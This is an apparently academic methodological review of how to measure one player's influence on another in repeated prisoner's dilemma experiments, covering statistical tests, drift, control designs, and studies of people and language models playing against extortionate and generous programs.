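A circular shift keeps all the rounds by moving those pushed off the end to the beginning, and its smallest possible p-value is 1/40. But it puts the last round next to the first, so defections near the end of the game would appear just before the opening. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) warns that the test is valid only if shifting doesn't change the distribution under the null hypothesis. Small shifts also barely alter a series with long runs. For this reason, *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) judges circular shifting impractical for short brain recordings. A target that learns during the match isn't stationary, so shifting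 its moves can also give false positives.

Re-pairing and shifting test for dependence in either direction. They would give a small p-value for a tit-for-tat source playing a target that ignores it, because the target influences the source. But rearranging the labels A and B directly tests whether the choice of source affected the targets, provided the researcher assigned the sources at random.

### Repeated runs of a language model

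A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the sampling temperature sets how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation. Apart from small numerical differences, 100 matches from the same prompt against the same deterministic program would be identical, so they would count as one observation.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of noise unless the lower temperature is itself of interest. Lowering it can distort the measured effect. Suppose that a model answers with a single word, and that a source reduces its probability of cooperating from 0.6 to 0.4. At temperature zero, its cooperation rate falls from 1 to 0, which is five times the real change. If a different source reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate stays at 1 and the effect is missed.

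*evalci* (2026) notes that, at higher temperatures, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison between two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference to find. In a repeated game, a researcher could make a similar comparison by labelling the same source A in half of the matches and B in the other half. If more than about 5% of such comparisons come out significant, something is wrong with the analysis.

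Repeating a prompt reduces uncertainty about how a model responds to that prompt, but not necessarily about how it behaves in general. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same description of a payoff-maximising player, once as plain prose and once as a bulleted list. When two copies of the model played each other, those given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Thirty runs with only the prose version could have measured GPT-5.2's cooperation rate precisely for that version while providing almost no information about its rate with the bulleted one.

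Suppose that a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reasonable wordings and 0.3 across runs of one wording. Thirty runs of a single wording appear to give a standard error of 0.3/√30, or about 0.05. But as an estimate of the model's behaviour across wordings, the result has a standard error of about 0.21, and more runs of that wording cannot bring it below 0.2. Splitting the 30 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 0.08. The analysis should then average the runs for each wording and use the ten averages, because pooling all 30 runs would treat them as independent.

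### Testing many things at once

Studies of language models often compare many models, prompts and measures. The 25 models that Affonso tracked form 300 pairs. If no two of them differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce 15 significant differences on average, and testing every pair on five measures would produce 75. Trying several pairs of windows and reporting the best makes false positives even more likely.

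The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 300 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.00017. A permutation test needs at least 5,999 rearrangements to produce a p-value that small. The correction also reduces power, so each condition needs about 570 matches instead of 210.

Ye and colleagues did not adjust their p-values for multiple comparisons. For prompt format alone, they had three formats, five kinds of opponent (four programs and another copy of the model) and two outcomes, which makes 30 comparisons for each model. Their 76-point gap, with a p-value below 0.001, passes the corrected threshold of 0.0017 (0.05 divided by 30), but a result with a p-value of 0.02 would not.

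Huynh and colleagues rely on averaging instead. They compared three models in two languages at three payoff levels of a public goods game, averaging 6 to 10 runs for each curve. Cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, and they argue that this difference is not random because it persists after averaging. But averages of so few runs can still differ by chance. With six runs of three players, each point on a curve comes from 18 decisions, so the gap between two curves can have a standard error of up to 0.17 even if all the decisions are independent. Ten consecutive rounds with a gap in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same runs. A pattern that recurs across models is better evidence, because each model's runs are separate. They could have tested for such a pattern by shuffling the language labels across whole runs within each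 model and payoff level, using one measure of decline chosen beforehand.

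## Learning, drift and end-of-game effects

Drift is change in the target's behaviour over time that the source's actions did not cause. It can produce a rise in cooperation that is too large to be chance. The clock, for example, begins to cooperate in round 5 of every match, so running more matches would only make its rise more statistically significant. People drift as they learn the game and as its end approaches. Other agents can drift for further reasons. For example, a learning program may follow a programmed schedule of random moves, and a language model's prompt may lengthen as the game goes on.

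### What people learn from match to match

If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both have reason to defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't secure cooperation in the last, so both have reason to defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't play this way at first, and experiments gave conflicting results on whether they learn to.

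When Selten and Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s, the round in which players meant to start defecting moved earlier, from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that the average round of first defection moved later over 20 matches, from below 2 to above 5. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) set out to explain this disagreement in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

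Embrey and colleagues re-analysed data from 340 people in five earlier experiments, then ran their own experiment with two sets of payoffs, "easy" and "difficult", and two match lengths, four and eight rounds. With the difficult payoffs, a player gained more by defecting on a cooperator and lost more by cooperating with a defector. Each person played 20 or 30 matches with the same payoffs and match length, and knew how long the matches were. Each match paired them with a randomly drawn partner, so no single partner could have caused a change that ran through the whole session.

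With the easy payoffs and eight rounds, cooperation in round 1 rose over the session to almost 90%, while cooperation in the last round fell to a low level. Cooperation held up for six rounds in the first few matches, but by the end of the session it dropped after four or five. The trend measure would therefore have become more negative as people gained experience.

Embrey and colleagues trace this to threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round, provided that nobody has defected yet, and defects from then on. In matches of eight or more rounds, less than half of first-match play fitted such a strategy. By the last match, the share was above 75% in all but one experimental condition. With experience, people made fewer stray defections early in a match, which raised cooperation, but they also began deliberate defection sooner, which lowered it. Among pairs that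 got past round 1 without a defection, the most common round of first defection moved one round earlier for every ten matches, although the average across all pairs moved later for much of the session. An experiment seemed to show people learning to cooperate or to defect depending on which change was faster.

The first process can change the measures even if the player's plan stays the same. Embrey and colleagues give the example of a player who always plans to defect from round 5 but carries out the plan correctly with probability 0.6 in early matches and 1 in later ones. Her average first defection moves later as the mistakes disappear, so she looks more cooperative.

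How cooperatively people open depends heavily on the game itself. Suppose that a player is choosing between always defecting and grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, and H the number of rounds. The two strategies are equally good if the chance that the partner is playing grim trigger is

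p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

A low p means that a player needs little trust to risk cooperating. In the table, p is derived from the experiment's values of g and ℓ.

| Payoffs and length | p | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | Rose to almost 90% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.39 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 0.85 | Fell to about 20% |

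One of the two middle versions is twice as long as the other, but their values of p are similar, and people cooperated about equally often in the first round of both. A researcher who compares one source in ten-round matches with another in four-round matches could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the sources.

People also bring expectations from earlier partners. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's choices. In the model, players start with beliefs about how partners behave and update them after every match. Simulations with the fitted models reproduced the main patterns, including the rise in cooperation in early rounds and the fall in late ones. A target that opens with defection may therefore be reacting to a partner from an earlier match.

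Learning and influence sometimes produce the same pattern of moves. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a study of people playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, players rarely cooperated again once they had defected. The study suggests that they may have been using a noisy form of grim trigger, in which case other players' defections set off the change, or that they may have been gradually learning to defect.

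### Fixed and shuffled partners

An experimenter can separate the effect of keeping the same partner from the effect of practice by having some people change partners every round. In such a comparison, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports human cooperation rates of 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. The data come from Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments*. They had 92 people play 100 rounds with one partner and another 96 play 100 rounds with a new partner each time, without telling either group when the game would end.

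Both groups had the same payoffs and the same number of rounds in which to learn them, so practice or tiredness alone can hardly explain a gap of 27.6 percentage points. But a target might cooperate more with a fixed partner because of what that partner has already done, or because it expects to meet the partner again and be rewarded or punished. Shuffling partners removes both reasons at once, so this comparison cannot separate them.

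Shuffled players were also influenced by other players. They still saw the last move of the partner they had just left, and 50 of the 96 said the other player's previous move affected their decisions, compared with 74 of the 92 in fixed pairs. If strangers' defections discouraged them from cooperating, their 28.5% cooperation rate is lower than it would have been without any influence. The average for fixed pairs also combines very different matches, because 30 people mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection and 32 a mixture.

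For language models, the comparison is harder to interpret because the experimenters changed three things at once. In the shuffled condition, they told the model that its opponent would change, left out the record of play with a particular opponent, and replaced the opponent with an agent that had no memory. Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%, and Gemma's fell from 93% to 88%. The experimenters also left independent repeat runs to future work, so each rate comes from one 100-round trial.

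### Exploration schedules and changing prompts

Programmers build a source of drift into reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. To discover which moves earn high rewards, such an agent has to try moves that it doesn't currently rate highest. A common rule is to choose a move at random with probability ε and otherwise make the preferred move, with ε falling on a fixed schedule.

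Suppose ε falls from 1 to 0.1 during training. An agent that always prefers cooperation cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2, which rises from 0.5 to 0.95. An agent that always prefers defection cooperates with probability ε/2, which falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The trend measure is +0.45 for the first and −0.45 for the second, although neither agent's preference has changed. Researchers can remove this effect by switching exploration off whenever they measure cooperation. Preferences may still change through learning, which the source can influence.

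A language model with fixed weights has no such schedule, but its prompt grows each round. In many of the settings that Liu and colleagues tested, models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. A model may therefore cooperate less in round 40 than in round 5 partly because its prompt contains a longer record. Software may also shorten the record or replace old rounds with a summary, which changes the prompt's format mid-match.

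Two robustness audits from 2026 indicate how much such changes can matter. Ye and colleagues and a follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, varied the format of the persona (the description of the player the model is to act as), the wording of the game and the format of the history. In ten-round matches, a model played either one of four fixed programs (tit-for-tat, random moves, constant cooperation and constant defection) or a copy of itself.

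Writing the history as sentences instead of a table lowered cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 by 6.2 percentage points. History format had no significant effect on cooperation in the other three models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had a difference of 13.8 points that might be noise. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. A description in terms of risk lowered DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by 6.7 points.

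These formats stayed the same throughout a match, so the audits didn't measure drift directly. But their results imply that a change of format between the early and late windows could look like influence. The experimenters' software also recorded a defection whenever a model twice failed to give a readable answer. If longer prompts make such failures more common, cooperation will appear to fall as the prompt grows.

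The follow-up also asked whether a difference in format matters more when two models play each other. For two formats of the same text, let Δ be the difference in cooperation rates against a given opponent. S(fixed) is the average size of Δ over the four programs, ignoring its sign, and S(LLM) is its size between two copies. The amplification is

A = S(LLM) − S(fixed)

The table gives the results for two changes to the persona, from prose to a bulleted list and from prose to a table.

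| Model | List: S(fixed) | List: S(LLM) | List: A | Table: S(fixed) | Table: S(LLM) | Table: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.75 | +0.48 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.78 | +0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.02 |

Every value of A except DeepSeek's +0.02 has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. *The Butterfly Effect* concludes that interaction can amplify or weaken the effect of a format, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the direction also depends on the format. Amplification makes sense in a repeated game, because a model that defects slightly more may provoke its opponent into defecting, which then gives the model more reason to defect. In such a pair, a fall in the target's cooperation may have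 begun with the target itself.

GPT-5.2's results with the table are hard to explain in this way. Ye and colleagues report that, against the program that always cooperates, the model earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have cooperated in every round with prose and defected in every round with the table, including round 1. Yet in the follow-up, two copies of the model that both had the table cooperated in about 97% of rounds, so at most 30% of their opening moves can have been defections. The model hasn't seen any of its opponent's moves in round 1, so those moves can't explain why it opened differently in the two settings. The prompts probably differed in some other way. If so, A partly reflects that difference and not only interaction.

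### Practice and unannounced endings

The simplest way to deal with learning is to let the targets practise before measuring their behaviour. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that people spent much of the first 25 rounds exploring, and warn that shorter experiments mostly capture this phase.

Practice does less to stabilise end-of-match defection, which was still moving earlier after 30 matches in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues. They describe a much longer study by Mao and colleagues, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved earlier there too, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week, which is more practice than most laboratories can offer.

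All targets should also practise with the same kind of partner, because practising against defectors will change what a target expects in the match. Practice affects a language model with fixed weights only if the record of it stays in the prompt.

An experimenter can reduce the end-of-game effect by not announcing when the game will end, as in the 60-round experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Players may still guess from the length of the session that the end is near. A random ending is more reliable. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, the long games continued after each round with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds, and the short games with probability 1/8. The expected number of remaining rounds therefore stayed the same throughout each game.

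The probability of another round, δ, has to be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing grim trigger earns an expected total of 3/(1−δ) by always cooperating and 5 + δ/(1−δ) by always defecting. Cooperation is at least as good only if δ is 1/2 or more. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, the experimenters guaranteed 20 rounds and then tossed a coin after each round to decide whether to continue. The coin toss makes δ 1/2, which would be exactly the borderline with these payoffs, so players who knew the procedure could have had reason to cooperate less as round 20 approached.

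Removing a known end also changes behaviour at the start. According to Embrey and colleagues, Dal Bó found in 2005 that people cooperated much more in round 1 of games with a random ending than in games with a fixed length and the same expected number of rounds, so results from one kind of game may not carry over to the other. If players have to know when the game ends, leaving out the last round won't remove the effect of knowing, since experienced players may start to defect several rounds earlier.

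### Subtracting a comparison group's change

Practice and random endings reduce drift, but some usually remains. Researchers can subtract it without knowing its cause if they have a comparison group that did not meet the source. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the change in the group that met the source.

Suppose every target plays ten rounds with the same programmed partner. The researcher then randomly assigns half the targets to play 30 rounds with the source, while the rest continue with the programmed partner.

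| Group | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the source | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Keeps the programmed partner | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| Difference | | | +0.10 |

Without the second group, the researcher might attribute a rise of 30 percentage points to the source. Comparing the two groups reduces that estimate to 10 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference in the trend measure would take about 210 matches per condition, by the calculation in the previous section.

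The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the first group had kept the programmed partner, its cooperation would also have risen by 20 points on average. Nobody can observe this, but random assignment makes the assumption reasonable because the groups then differ only by chance before round 11. If the targets had chosen their own partners, those who picked the source might have been faster learners, and their cooperation might have risen by 30 points even with the programmed partner.

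Unequal starting points are a problem even when both groups learn in the same way. Suppose a comparison group rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while the group with the source rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The difference-in-differences is again +0.10, but the comparison group's rate doubled while the other group's grew by only three quarters. If drift multiplies cooperation rates instead of adding to them, the source reduced cooperation.

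Some of the 20 points in the comparison group may come from the programmed partner encouraging cooperation rather than from drift. Subtracting the 20 points removes any such influence along with the drift, so the remaining 10 points are the source's influence relative to that partner.

Without the first ten rounds with a common partner, the early rate would already include the source's influence, and subtracting that rate could remove some or all of the influence.

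With random assignment, the researcher could also compare just the two late rates, which differ by 15 points in the example. Both methods give the right answer on average. If the early and late rates have the same variance σ² across targets and correlation r, the change has variance 2σ²(1−r), so subtracting the early rate makes the estimate more precise only if r is above 0.5.

### Playing against a recording

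A comparison partner that behaves differently from the source shows whether the source's behaviour matters, but leaves open which part of it does. The source may cooperate more often than the comparison partner, and it may also respond to what the target does. A yoked control separates these by giving a second target the same moves without the responses:

1. A target plays a live match against the source, and the researcher records the source's moves.
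2. A second target plays a match of the same length, in which it sees those recorded moves in the same order, whatever it does itself.
3. The researcher compares the cooperation rates of the live and yoked targets over many such pairs.

Both targets see the source cooperate equally often and at the same points in the match. They have the same time to learn the game and the same number of rounds left at each point. For language models, the record in the prompt has the same length and format. In the definition of influence, A is the source's strategy and B is a fixed list of moves that the strategy once produced. The difference between the groups is the effect of the source's responsiveness.

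A yoked control can't reveal the influence of a source that ignores the target. If the source always cooperates, the live and recorded matches are identical, so the expected difference between them is zero even if the source's constant cooperation strongly affects the target.

A positive difference also doesn't prove that the targets noticed they were getting a response. Suppose the source plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, half of the targets always defect, and the other half also play tit-for-tat. In live matches, the two groups of targets have cooperation rates of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Among the yoked targets, the constant defectors still score 0. The tit-for-tat players score 1 if their recording came from a match with another tit-for-tat player, but only 0.2 if it came from a match with a constant defector. With random pairing, the yoked average is 0.3.

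The source's responsiveness raised average cooperation by 20 percentage points, even though each target followed the same rule in both conditions. The live tit-for-tat players cooperated more because the source returned their cooperation, whereas half of their yoked counterparts were punished for another player's moves.

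## Assigning opponents at random

The most direct way to measure influence is to assign each target at random to one of two programmed sources, A or B, and subtract the average cooperation rate under B from the rate under A. Both groups learn the game and approach its end together, so drift affects both rates equally and cancels in the subtraction. The researcher therefore needs no early window.

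The sources in such an experiment are usually fixed-strategy opponents, programs that follow a known rule throughout the match. If the sources were people told to be tough, some would soften when the target retaliated and others wouldn't, so "source plays A" would mean different things in different matches. Affonso likewise uses fixed opponents with language models because an opponent that adapts would behave differently towards each model.

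A program applies the same rule to every target, but its moves can depend on the target's. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates more with cooperative targets. A researcher comparing two programs therefore shouldn't look only at matches in which they cooperated equally often. This would select matches partly by the targets' own behaviour and bring back the differences between groups of targets that random assignment had removed.

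The two groups should cooperate about equally often in round 1, before the programs have had any influence, so comparing their round 1 cooperation rates is a check on the assignment. Language models can be reset between matches, so their opponents don't need to be assigned at random.

### Zero-determinant strategies

Much of the evidence from this design comes from zero-determinant strategies, the family that includes Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies. A zero-determinant strategy is a memory-one strategy that forces the two players' long-run average payoffs onto a straight line, whatever the other player does:

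π(target) − k = s × (π(source) − k)

Here π is a player's average payoff per round, k is a baseline and s is the slope of the line. An extortionate strategy sets k to 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and Press and Dyson's multiple of three corresponds to a slope of 1/3. A generous strategy sets k to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the same slope, if the players' payoffs are below 3, the target's shortfall is a third of the source's.

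The table gives the probability that each of four such programs cooperates, in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round.

| Program | First round | Both cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Only the target cooperated | Both defected | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2/3 |
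| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 2/3 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 1/3 |

Because the slopes are positive, a target can raise its own long-run payoff only by raising the source's, and always cooperating is the most profitable reply to all four programs. By switching from constant defection to constant cooperation, a target gains 0.91 per round against strong extortion and 0.77 against strong generosity, where its payoff rises from 2.23 to 3. The gains for the mild programs are 1.54 and 1.43. The two programs in each pair therefore reward cooperation about equally but split the payoffs differently. When the target always cooperates, strong extortion gives the source almost twice as much as the target, while either generous program gives both players 3.

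Random assignment can't distinguish a change in an agent's strategy from a fixed strategy's reaction to these programs. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in every round with both generous programs. Against strong extortion, it cooperates in only about 2.2 of 60 rounds on average, because both players answer mutual defection with more defection.

### People against the four programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) randomly assigned 60 biology students to the four programs, 16 to each strong program and 14 to each mild one. The students played 60 rounds for small sums of money. They didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

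With the strong and mild versions combined, the students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The difference of 33.5 percentage points (p < 0.001, with the match as the unit of analysis) estimates the effect of facing a generous program rather than an extortionate one. The extortionate programs outscored their own opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

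The trend measure gives a much smaller difference:

| Program | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 53.0% | 76.0% | +23.0 points |
| Extortionate | 30.3% | 39.7% | +9.4 points |
| Difference | 22.7 points | 36.3 points | 13.6 points |

Students' cooperation rose 13.6 points more against the generous programs than against the extortionate ones, but the final gap between the two groups was 36.3 points, because a gap of 22.7 points was already there in the first ten rounds. Because the students were assigned to groups at random, the programs' influence probably caused most of this early gap. The generous programs open with cooperation and the extortionate ones with defection, so the two groups had seen different behaviour by round 2. A difference-in-differences that uses the first ten rounds as its baseline subtracts this early influence.

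The disagreement disappears when the groups start at the same cooperation rate. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the same data and reported how often students cooperated with the two strong programs in the first and last three rounds. In the first three rounds, the students cooperated 31.3% of the time against both programs. In the last three, they cooperated 33.3% of the time against strong extortion and 85.4% against strong generosity. The difference in trends and the final gap are both 52.1 points.

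Giving every target the same first partner, as in the difference-in-differences example, would also make the groups start level. Language models may respond to the later change of partner within a single match. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which includes a tournament against 240 classical strategies, reports that the models adapted rapidly when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game.

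The rise against generosity was significant (p = 0.002) and the rise against extortion was not (p = 0.258). That alone doesn't show that the rises differed, because a rise that isn't significant may still be real. The students were also more divided than the averages show. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14% of those facing extortion cooperated every time, and a third refused to cooperate. Against generosity, more than 63% cooperated every time and only one of the 30 refused.

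Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski argue that students cooperated less with extortionate programs than with generous ones, even though cooperation paid about equally well against both, because they were punishing unfairness at their own expense. Cooperating 10 percentage points less against strong extortion cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. The researchers doubt that the students simply needed more time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complex.

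But some programs are easier to learn from than others. An extortionate program never cooperates after mutual defection, so the student has to accept a payoff of zero for a round before seeing any reward for cooperating. In the same situation, the strongly generous program restarts cooperation by itself 36% of the time.

### Longer matches and known programs

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested whether match length or students' beliefs about their opponent mattered. They had 256 students play against a strategy of either strong extortion or strong generosity. Matches lasted at least 60 or 500 rounds, after which each further round had a 10% chance of being the last. Half of the students knew that they were playing a fixed computer program, and the rest knew only that they had a fixed opponent. Each of the eight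 combinations had 32 students.

| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Trend against extortion | Trend against generosity | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Rose | Rose | Similar |
| 500 | No | Fell | Rose | Higher against generosity |
| 60 | Yes | No significant trend | Rose | Higher against generosity |
| 60 | No | No significant trend | Rose | Higher against generosity |

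In the long matches against a known program, the cooperation rate against extortion rose from 0.563 in the first 100 rounds to 0.757 in the last 100, and the rate against generosity rose from 0.513 to 0.716. Extortion became the more profitable strategy, averaging 2.94 points per round compared with 2.26 for generosity.

Neither a longer match nor knowing about the program was enough alone. Students who didn't know about the program cooperated less and less with the extortionate program over 500 rounds. Those who knew but played only 60 rounds still cooperated more with the generous one. So a program's influence relative to another's depends on the length of the match and on what the targets believe about their opponent.

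Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The information may also have discouraged punishment, since punishing a fixed program cannot change its behaviour. The researchers leave open whether people would react the same way to a human with a fixed strategy.

The rates in the long informed matches were similar, at 0.684 against extortion and 0.645 against generosity over all 500 rounds, but the experiment doesn't show that they were equal. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to +0.18, which rules out a gap in favour of generosity as large as the one in the 2014 experiment, but not a smaller one. The students also varied much more against generosity, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in the last 100 rounds compared with 0.22 against extortion. One possible reason is that some students were content to defect constantly, which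 still earns 2.23 per round against the generous program.

Both programs may have influenced people even if their relative influence is near zero. Cooperation rose by about 20 points against both. The programs may have taught people to cooperate, or people may have cooperated more over time in any long match. Two programs are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The 2014 experiment has the same limitation. Suppose the students would have cooperated in 35% of rounds against a program that tossed a coin. Relative to the coin, generosity would have raised cooperation by about 33 points and extortion would have had almost no effect. If they would have cooperated in 65% of rounds, extortion discouraging cooperation would account for nearly all of the gap between the two groups. A third group playing against the coin would measure both effects, but only relative to the coin.

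### Simulating selfish and fair-minded learners

McAvoy and colleagues used simulations to test whether people who cared only about their own payoff would have behaved like the students. Each simulated learner began with a 0.35 probability of cooperating in every situation and had 100 chances to revise its memory-one strategy. At each chance, it compared its strategy with a slightly different one, and a selfish learner switched if the new strategy gave it a higher payoff.

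A second kind of learner switched if the new strategy raised the two players' total payoff or, on other occasions, if it narrowed the gap between their payoffs. It judged by the total with probability

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the current payoff gap and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. The larger the gap, the more often this learner tried to narrow it.

The selfish learners came to cooperate equally with strong extortion and strong generosity. The fair-minded learners came to cooperate fully with generosity but not with extortion, which is closer to what the students did. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that selfish learning can't explain the students' behaviour. They also note that the gap in cooperation between extortion and generosity was larger for the strong pair (29.6% against 70.3%) than for the mild pair (39.5% against 64.8%), where fairness and payoff conflict less.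 With only 14 to 16 students per program, however, the two gaps could easily differ by chance.

The simulated selfish learners could also reliably tell whether a new strategy would earn more, whereas the students had to judge this from a few noisy rounds. The simulations are therefore evidence against well-informed selfish learning, but not against slow selfish learning.

The 500-round matches provide better evidence on this point. Students who didn't know their opponent was a computer program had plenty of time to learn, yet they cooperated less and less with an extortionate one. Time did matter for those who knew. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference between extortion and generosity disappears when people know that their opponent is a computer, but in the experiment by Wang and colleagues this happened only in the 500-round matches.

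### Language models against the same programs

Jung and colleagues used these four programs in 30-round matches with language models as part of their Social Dynamics Evaluation (SODE). Unlike the students, the models knew exactly how long each match would last.

SODE has two measures for these matches. The regime difference is the model's cooperation rate against generosity minus its rate against extortion. The drop after betrayal is the model's probability of cooperating after both players cooperated, minus its probability of cooperating after it cooperated and the program defected.

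| Model | Type | Regime difference | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

With 100 matches on each side, the 95% interval around a regime difference extends at most 0.14 either way. Qwen and DeepSeek clearly behaved differently towards the two kinds of program, but the differences for the other three models may be due to chance. The regime difference was about 0.34 for the students in the 2014 experiment, and would be about 0.89 for a tit-for-tat player over 30 rounds.

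Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but don't reason at length before answering, often comply passively and are easy to exploit. They think reasoning models put too much weight on immediate payoffs. In one match, Qwen estimated that the program cooperated half the time, and it defected because defecting had the higher expected payoff for that round (3 instead of 1.5). Its calculation left out how its move would affect later rounds.

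A low regime difference isn't necessarily a fault, though. The models had instructions to maximise their total score, and the most profitable long-run reply to all four programs is constant cooperation, which gives a difference of zero, as does constant defection. The students in the long informed matches had a difference close to zero while cooperating in about two thirds of rounds. A researcher should therefore report the two cooperation rates alongside their difference.

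Random assignment doesn't protect the measured drop in cooperation after betrayal from confounding in the same way, because the model's own moves affect how often each situation arises. A generous program never defects straight after mutual cooperation, so betrayals are more common in matches against extortionate programs. If the researcher pools rounds from all four programs, part of the drop may reflect the regime difference.

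The reminder about total scores, which delayed Qwen's first defection, also raised Qwen's regime difference from 0.53 to 0.80. Llama's barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. In their summary, Jung and colleagues compare Qwen's 0.80 with the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models instead of its earlier 0.53, which makes the effect look almost twice as large as it was. They tested the reminder on only one model of each type.

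The rest of SODE covers reputation and groups. In single-round games, reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with opponents that had a high public score for past cooperation than with opponents with a low one. The difference was 37 points for instruction-tuned models. Telling a model that its choice would be public raised cooperation by about 12 points for reasoning models and 4 for instruction-tuned ones.

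In the group test, five copies of a model played ten-round matches with one another, and in some groups two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating. The presence of these two raised the cooperation rate of the uninstructed copies by 0.14 for Qwen, 0.12 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for Olmo, but lowered it by about 0.12 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemma.

All five models are small, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

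### Sources that adapt

A fixed program allows a clean comparison, but most real sources adapt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the games with fixed partners, they tested every combination of models, so each model met the same set of partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

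Payoffs are scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.587 with fixed partners. When a random draw gave them new partners every round, the average fell to 0.321 if they could see their partners' recent records, and to 0.227 if they could also see the records of those partners' earlier partners. In games played only once, it was 0.072.

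Some models depended much more than others on keeping the same partner. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from 0.650 with fixed partners to 0.200 with changing partners and the shorter record, while Qwen3-30B fell only from 0.535 to 0.399.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the cooperation produced by repetition falls drastically when partners vary. Their comparison, like the earlier ones of fixed and shuffled partners, can't isolate any partner's influence, because varying the partners also changes what players see and expect. The averages measure payoffs instead of cooperation, and have reported margins of 0.10 to 0.14.

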